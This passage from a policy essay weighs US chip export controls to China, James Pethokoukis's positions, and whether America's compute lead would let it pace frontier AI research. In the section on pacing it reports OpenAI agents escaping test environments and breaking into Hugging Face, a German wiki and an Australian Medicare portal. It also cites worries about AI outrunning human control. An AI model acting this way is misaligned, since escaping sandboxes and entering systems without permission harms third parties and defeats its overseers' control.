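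- **January 2026.** The administration opened a licensing route for the H200, while interest grew in Congress in restricting remote access, in which a customer rents chips in a distant data centre instead of buying them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the two developments as mixed signals about what the United States wants the controls to achieve.

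### Do controls help China build its own chips?

Supporters of strict controls think China cannot replace what it loses. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* cites estimates that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, pays 40 to 50% more than Taiwan's TSMC to make comparable chips, and that the share of its chips that are usable is only about a third of TSMC's. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire argues that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia and that the controls should stay.

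Nvidia also can't make enough chips for everyone, so a chip sold to China may be one that an American company doesn't get. CSIS's *Export Controls* reports this worry about the H200. In that case, each sale reduces America's supply as well as adding to China's. If America had ten chips and China had one, moving a single chip from America to China would cut the ratio from 10:1 to 4.5:1.

The opposing view is that scarcity gives China a reason to build its own industry. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) makes this case, and Steinfeld (2025) adds that Chinese firms may develop in directions the United States cannot control. On this view, it is better to sell China the chips. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) says exports take revenue from Chinese chipmakers, fund Nvidia's next generation of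 research and keep Chinese labs reliant on American technology. ITIF opposes the 25% fee on these sales because it undermines those benefits.

The controls probably did speed up China's efforts, though Beijing wanted its own chip industry well before 2022. Selling chips again might not slow those efforts. In *Back to the Future*, on the H20 decision, Rhodium Group doubted that Beijing would agree to stay dependent on American technology, and the H200's first months support that view. In May 2026, a Washington Times opinion article that favoured sales reported that the Commerce Secretary had testified that no H200 sales were yet final and that China's own policy was an impediment. By turning down chips it badly needs, Beijing has shown that it has already decided to depend on its own.

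The argument that export controls backfire also applies much better to chips than to the machines that make them, because imported Nvidia chips compete with Huawei's while imported machines help Huawei's suppliers. Someone could consistently support selling China the H200 and blocking the machines. Miller and his fellow podcasters also thought manufacturing tools and advanced memory might matter more than Nvidia's chips.

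ICLE observes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, bases his case for strict controls on transformative AI arriving within two or three years. If it does, a few years of chip shortages in China could matter enormously, even if China ends up with a stronger chip industry in the 2030s. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* draws the opposite conclusion from a longer timeline. I find the case for controls stronger at present, partly because Chinese labs seem to be feeling the shortage. According to Asia Society, they have had to use inferior hardware or rent computing power abroad, which is the kind of difficulty the controls are supposed to cause.

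### What Pethokoukis has said about controls

Pethokoukis has said little about whether to export chips, though the subject of semiconductors plainly interests him. He interviewed Chris Miller, the author of *Chip War*, for AEI's *Chris Miller* (2024) podcast. He also introduced Miller in the newsletter's *5 Quick Questions for AEI scholar Chris Miller* by noting how central semiconductors are to debates over industrial policy and national security.

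July 2025 would have been a natural time for Pethokoukis to take a position on chip exports, but he did not do so in two pieces he published that month. On 16 July, just after the H20 reversal, *Bracing for China Shock 2.0* (Pethokoukis, 2025) urged America to build on its strengths and avoid "state capitalism cosplay". It linked to two headlines about Nvidia and China without comment. A week later he reviewed Trump's AI Action Plan in *Trump's New AI Plan Is Necessary but Insufficient* (AEI, 2025). He liked its emphasis on pushing the frontier forward but worried that it ignored superintelligence. As an example of what a fuller plan might contain, he mentioned a paper that calls for "tighter compute controls", but he did not say whether he agreed or mention the H20.

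His longest discussion of compute is an August 2026 podcast for Faster, Please! with Ryan Fedasiuk, an AEI fellow who studies US–China relations. Nearly all the opinions are Fedasiuk's. He estimates that America leads China about 20-fold in producing compute, and that the lead is narrowing. He expects China to flood the world with subsidised chips eventually, as it did with solar cells. Until then, he wants American chips in data centres in the Gulf, Southeast Asia and Japan, with security measures to keep them away from Chinese companies. He says the United States faces "difficult choices" about whom to supply, because every chip sent to Singapore means a customer in Des Moines has to wait.

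Pethokoukis mostly raises questions. He asks whether the race has a finish line, which is Helen Toner's old objection, and whether the American lead is permanent. He remarks that China doesn't need to sell the best chips, only good enough ones at a reasonable price. His one serious worry is that a preoccupation with security could lead the government to restrict AI at home by locking models down and keeping people from using them. He takes no stance on restricting chip sales to China and has made no clear statement about the H200.

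### Two ways to keep a lead

America can preserve its AI lead over China by moving faster or by slowing China down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American labs are 12 months ahead and that export controls will delay Chinese labs by six months over the next two years. The lead would grow to 18 months if American labs kept going at full speed, and would still be 12 months if they stopped for six months to work on safety.

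People therefore combine the two positions in different ways. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wants America to race ahead because it thinks "traditional containment strategies won't work". Zvi Mowshowitz fears losing control of AI far more than Pethokoukis does, but he also opposes chip sales. In *Selling H200s to China Is Unwise and Unpopular*, he calls access to compute America's greatest advantage in AI. The Foundation for American Innovation warns in *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* that without controls China would soon overtake the United States, since it has fewer obstacles to building power plants and data centres. If that is right, the United States would need export controls as well as speed to stay ahead.

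The example works only if controls slow Chinese research, not just the spread of Chinese products, and Chinese labs can't copy or steal American models during the pause. But to the extent that controls work, they weaken the China argument against a short American slowdown, because they delay China by some of the time the slowdown would take. They might also help with a mutual slowdown, since Washington could offer chips in exchange for limits that both sides can check. Pethokoukis has called for talks between the AI powers, but he hasn't said whether the talks should cover chips.

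## The 2026 calls to slow AI and the size of the American lead

In spring 2026 the Trump administration was deciding what to do about frontier models as well as the chips they run on. Anthropic had unveiled Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities, on 6 April. Pethokoukis noted a month later that it had rattled Vice President Vance. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported in mid-May that disagreement among officials was delaying a federal response, and that Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Beijing had left them little time.

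On 20 May, expecting an executive order on AI safety within days, Pethokoukis urged Washington to let concern about China influence its AI policy. He asked readers to imagine a news alert in late 2022 reporting that a Chinese company, perhaps Alibaba, Tencent or a mysterious startup called DeepSeek, had unveiled a powerful language model and that American efforts were a year or two behind. In that scenario, he wrote, America gets social media and Communist China gets "humanity's last invention."

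The story makes second place feel alarming, but in it America falls behind because Silicon Valley was busy with social media, not because of a regulator. Chinese labs have also had to catch up. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that the best Chinese models, once 12 to 14 months behind the American ones, were only two or three months behind by the spring of 2026, even though Washington had been tightening its chip controls. If Chinese labs could recover that much ground with fewer chips, American labs could probably have done so with more.

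### From recommendation to forecast

In late July Pethokoukis wrote that fear of self-improving AI might lead to a slowdown after all. A few days later, his summary of the post in *FP! Week In Review #43* (Pethokoukis, 2026) gave five reasons why he had doubted that government would do much to delay AI: he had watched attempts to regulate social media, AI promised enormous benefits, politics was polarised, the Trump administration could not carry out a major governance effort, and the United States was competing with China. Here he cited China to explain why he had not expected a slowdown, rather than to argue against one.

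In May Pethokoukis recommended a policy, but here he forecasts what governments will do. Only one of the five reasons concerns China, so he could have made much the same forecast if Beijing had offered to slow down too.

He was now less sure of it. More than a thousand people in the AI industry had signed a letter asking Washington to help "deliberately pace the frontier", chief executives were issuing warnings, the public was turning against data centres, and OpenAI's models had hacked another company. He still favoured continued progress and didn't expect profit-seeking companies to slow down on their own, but he thought the letter showed that they recognised their collective action problem, in which a company willing to slow down along with its rivals may still refuse to go first. He also wondered whether forecasters on Metaculus and Kalshi had been expecting a slowdown, since their predicted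 dates for AGI kept moving later despite rapid progress. He offered this only as a theory, and forecasters may have had technical doubts instead.

Two weeks earlier, in *Superintelligence soon*, Pethokoukis (2026) reviewed AI 2040, the sequel to AI 2027 from Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project. Its preferred "Plan A" is a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040. His summary in Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* compares the plan to the pause campaign of early 2023. Although China is central to the plan, his main objection is economic. In the scenario, the American economy grows by 50% in 2032 and then doubles every year on average through 2037, while employment falls to 12%. He thinks the public would never accept this, and points out that Rhode Island had just regulated self-checkouts to protect jobs.

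He also suggests that one absurd premise may discredit a whole scenario. That is too harsh, because the document combines dozens of separate guesses. Even if the growth figures were badly wrong, a deal with Beijing could still be a good idea, though slower change would make it less urgent.

Pethokoukis also does not mention China when he explains the campaign for a permanent ban on superintelligence. On 21 September, in *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, Pethokoukis (2026) attributed such calls to a dislike, across the political spectrum, of the risk and disruption that markets and technology bring. In August, in *AI frontier models as America's new frontier*, Pethokoukis (2026) had accused professional activists of using data centres to attack AI, and through it human freedom. Some of these people may have the motives he describes and still be right about the danger.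 The campaign supports his 2023 fear that precaution would one day lead to demands for a permanent halt. However, most of the proposals company leaders made that autumn were far milder than a ban.

### The case for pacing

Pacing means running frontier AI research below its maximum speed while development and use continue. A government could do this by capping the compute labs use for research. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had all called for pacing by mid-September, after a summer of incidents described in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Parrack, 2026). OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also turned a German software wiki into a message board and got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations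 of misbehaviour by its agents. The larger worry is that AI systems will help build their own successors faster than people can keep control of them.

Amodei accepts much of the China argument. In his critical essay *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) reports Amodei's view that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world. Like Schmidt in 2025, Amodei fears coming second but is wary of racing at full speed. Bauschard complains that Amodei asserts the danger more than he demonstrates it. This leaves open how large a lead would matter, in which capabilities, and for how long. It is also unclear why we should assume that America would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances.

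Pethokoukis doesn't appear to have published a direct reply to Amodei's proposal, unless his AEI article of 15 September, "Losing the AGI Race to China Would Be Bad", is one. The title repeats his oldest claim, which Amodei shares. When Pethokoukis asked Fedasiuk about the industry letter on his Faster, Please! podcast in August, Fedasiuk said many people were rightly concerned about slowing America's advantage, but he also called the letter an interesting signal and didn't know where it would lead. Pethokoukis said that analysts who see AI as one more general-purpose technology see no reason to slow down, but he didn't say whether he was one of them.

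### What safety rules cost

Whether slowing down would end America's lead depends on how large a slowdown people propose. In 2025 Scott Alexander estimated on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, what the safety rules then under discussion would cost. The main bills, in California and New York, would require the largest companies to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could hack critical infrastructure or help make biological weapons.

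Two nonprofits already ran such tests, on budgets that Alexander put at $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for OpenAI to do the same, about a thousandth of his low estimate of $25 billion for training GPT-6. People at AI labs told him that delay and complexity would push the true cost to around 1%. Outside audits and checks on the location of chips, which he expected safety advocates to ask for next, might add another 1%. If America could otherwise train a model ten times as large as China's best, the combined 2% would reduce that to about 9.8 times.

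These are rough numbers from a supporter of the rules, but they leave a lot of room for error. If he is wrong by a factor of ten and the rules add 20%, the advantage is still more than eightfold. He compares this with selling China advanced chips freely, which by one projection would cut America's compute advantage to about twofold.

Alexander thinks rules on how people use AI could do more damage. Colorado's 2024 law requires schools, hospitals and businesses that make decisions with AI to assess it every year for discrimination. By his account, China's strategy is to accept slightly weaker models and put them to work faster in factories, schools and drones, so a rule that discourages ordinary organisations from adopting AI helps China where it is strongest. This argument conflicts with Pethokoukis's preference in 2025 for regulating particular uses, including discriminatory ones, over limiting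 how companies train models. He could answer that he also wants federal law to override state rules like Colorado's, and that a lighter national rule would do less harm.

The 1–2% estimate doesn't show that pacing would cause only a small delay, since pacing is meant to slow research. Alexander accepts that competition with China would become a relevant objection if safety rules slowed American AI substantially, especially once China solves its chip shortage, which he expects in the 2030s.

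### What America is ahead in

In an analysis for Forethought, a research organisation, Parrack assumes that pacing is wise on safety grounds and considers only whether the American lead is large enough to allow this larger slowdown. Parrack's answer depends on separating the lead in research from the lead in compute. American labs are only a few months ahead in research, but the country has about nine times as much AI compute as China, an advantage that should take years to erode.

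Nine times the compute produces less than nine times the research speed, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack compares one leading American lab with one Chinese counterpart and gives the American lab about 3.5 times as much compute, which lets it run more experiments at once and employ more AI researchers. Parrack estimates that its research would go about 1.9 times as fast as the Chinese lab's if both had equally good models.

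That is close to the square root of 3.5, and assuming that speed grows with the square root of research compute gives a rough idea of how pacing would affect the American lead. If the American lab used two-sevenths of its research compute, it would match the Chinese lab's speed. If it used four-sevenths, it would have twice the Chinese lab's compute and go about 1.4 times as fast, leaving three-sevenths for work on safety and security. On these figures, America could slow down considerably and still extend its lead.

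A lab working 1.9 times as fast as its rival should gain nearly 11 months on it every year, yet Asia Society reports that the gap has been shrinking. Copying probably explains much of this discrepancy. *Let's compete with China on AI social impact* (Elgan, 2026) lists the ways American advances reach China, including open models, hiring, theft, and distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. If Chinese labs depend on copying, a six-month American delay would shrink the American lead by less than six months, because those labs would have less to copy. If they can now advance just as fast on their own, the delay would shrink the lead by the full six months.

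Parrack treats copying as another reason for pacing, because a lead that China can steal overnight is worthless and labs need time to secure themselves against spies. Parrack also thinks a steadier pace might lose no time. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks or months. This argument holds only if going more slowly would have prevented those setbacks, which is plausible for the escapes but harder to show for a failed training run.

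The compute lead matters for using AI as well as for improving it. With models of equal quality, America could run about nine times as many AI workers as China, including several defenders against every AI attacker. If China used half its compute for research and America used the same amount, America would have 17 times as much left for everything else (8.5 units against 0.5, counting China's total as 1). If four American labs each matched China's whole research effort, America would still have 14 times as much left.

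Other observers agree more about the American lead in compute than about the lead in models. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (Hoover Institution, November 2026), Dan Wang estimates that the United States has roughly seven times as much compute as China and that its labs are six to nine months ahead. When the Chinese startup Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Pethokoukis thought it was about as good as Claude Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's flagship until the month before. Kimi K3 topped a popular coding benchmark while American models led on broader measures, so the size of the gap depends partly on what people test.

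### What a six-month delay does

The table shows how two kinds of six-month delay would affect these estimates, assuming that China continues at its present speed and that compute in both countries would otherwise double every year (an invented rate).

| American lead | Before | After six months without frontier research | After six months without new data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, per Asia Society | 2–3 months | China leads by 3–4 months | Little change at first |
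| Research, per Wang | 6–9 months | Between level and 3 months ahead | Little change at first |
| Compute, per Wang | 7 to 1 | 7 to 1 | 4.9 to 1 |
| Compute, per Parrack | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 6.4 to 1 |

A complete halt to research could therefore erase America's whole lead in models, as Pethokoukis fears, without reducing its lead in compute. Pacing research at half speed for six months would set America back only three months, leaving it three to six months ahead on Wang's figures and about level on Asia Society's.

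The last column supports one of Pethokoukis's own arguments. In July New York imposed a year-long moratorium on very large new data centres. In his summary of that week's posts for Faster, Please!, he expected the wider backlash to make data centres slower and more expensive to build, to the "great delight" of Chinese AI companies and the Communist Party. One state's moratorium will mostly send construction elsewhere, but a national freeze would use up the advantage that lets the US slow research without falling behind. People who accept Parrack's case for pacing therefore have good reason to agree with Pethokoukis about data centres.

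### Whether America could catch up again

Others on his side of the debate make a stronger claim, that America might never regain a lost lead. *The AI danger that matters most?*, a Washington Post column by Thiessen (2026), relies on Chris Brose, president of the defence technology company Anduril. If the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles, America could have caught up by building more. Brose argues that with AI, the feedback loop Schmidt described could make catching up impossible. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further in September, saying there is "no day after tomorrow" if China wins.

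Parrack's numbers allow a rough test. Suppose a pause left America three months behind. At 1.9 times China's speed, it would gain nine-tenths of a month every month and catch up in a little over three months. However, the 1.9 figure assumes that both sides have equally good models. If a three-month lead almost doubled the speed of Chinese research, America's extra compute would no longer be enough to catch up, and Brose would be right.

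Chinese labs' success in closing the gap suggests that leads have not worked this way so far, though self-improvement may only be starting to matter. If self-improvement does become that powerful, Alexander's 2023 dilemma applies, since such AI will also be the hardest to control. Brose's argument is then a reason both to avoid falling behind and to slow down, and it provides no basis for choosing between them.

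### How much depends on Beijing

Pethokoukis's AEI colleague Hal Brands thinks America can slow down without losing its lead. In AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), he adds that a country considering pausing or pacing must also get serious about "ensuring reciprocal Chinese restraint". If both countries stop for six months, a three-month lead remains a three-month lead, and no one has to guess how quickly America could catch up. Brands is more cautious than Parrack, who thinks America could ease off alone.

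The length of the slowdown explains much of this difference. America's surplus of compute can offset a partial slowdown while China is short of chips. But by Alexander's account, Beijing expects to catch up in chip production in about ten years, so the surplus may not last until 2040. The AI Futures Project therefore bases its long delay on an agreement with China. Without one, a slowdown that long would leave America relying on a lead that China has had a decade to reduce.

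Many people in AI rule out such an agreement in advance. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears: America must slow down before it builds something that escapes human control, it can't unless China does, China won't, and therefore America can't. Parrack disputes the claim that America can't slow down unless China does, at least for pacing. The claim that China won't slow down is a forecast, and Thompson has heard many intelligent people defend it just after admitting they are not China experts.

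Beijing's plans also depend on what American labs do. Fedasiuk told Pethokoukis that Mythos sent a "tremor" through China's national security apparatus, and that officials there wanted to know when China could have such a model. That suggests American breakthroughs push China to go faster, but American restraint wouldn't necessarily slow it down.

The two governments have at least begun to discuss the subject. AI was on the agenda for the Beijing summit in May. Two weeks earlier, three American policy researchers had travelled to China to discuss the danger of losing control of AI, and in *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) they called for cooperation. Trump and Xi were due to take up AI security again at the White House on 24 September. The day before, Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, guessed that Xi might respond to a request to slow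 down by saying that if Americans are worried that their AI is spinning out of control, they should do something about it.
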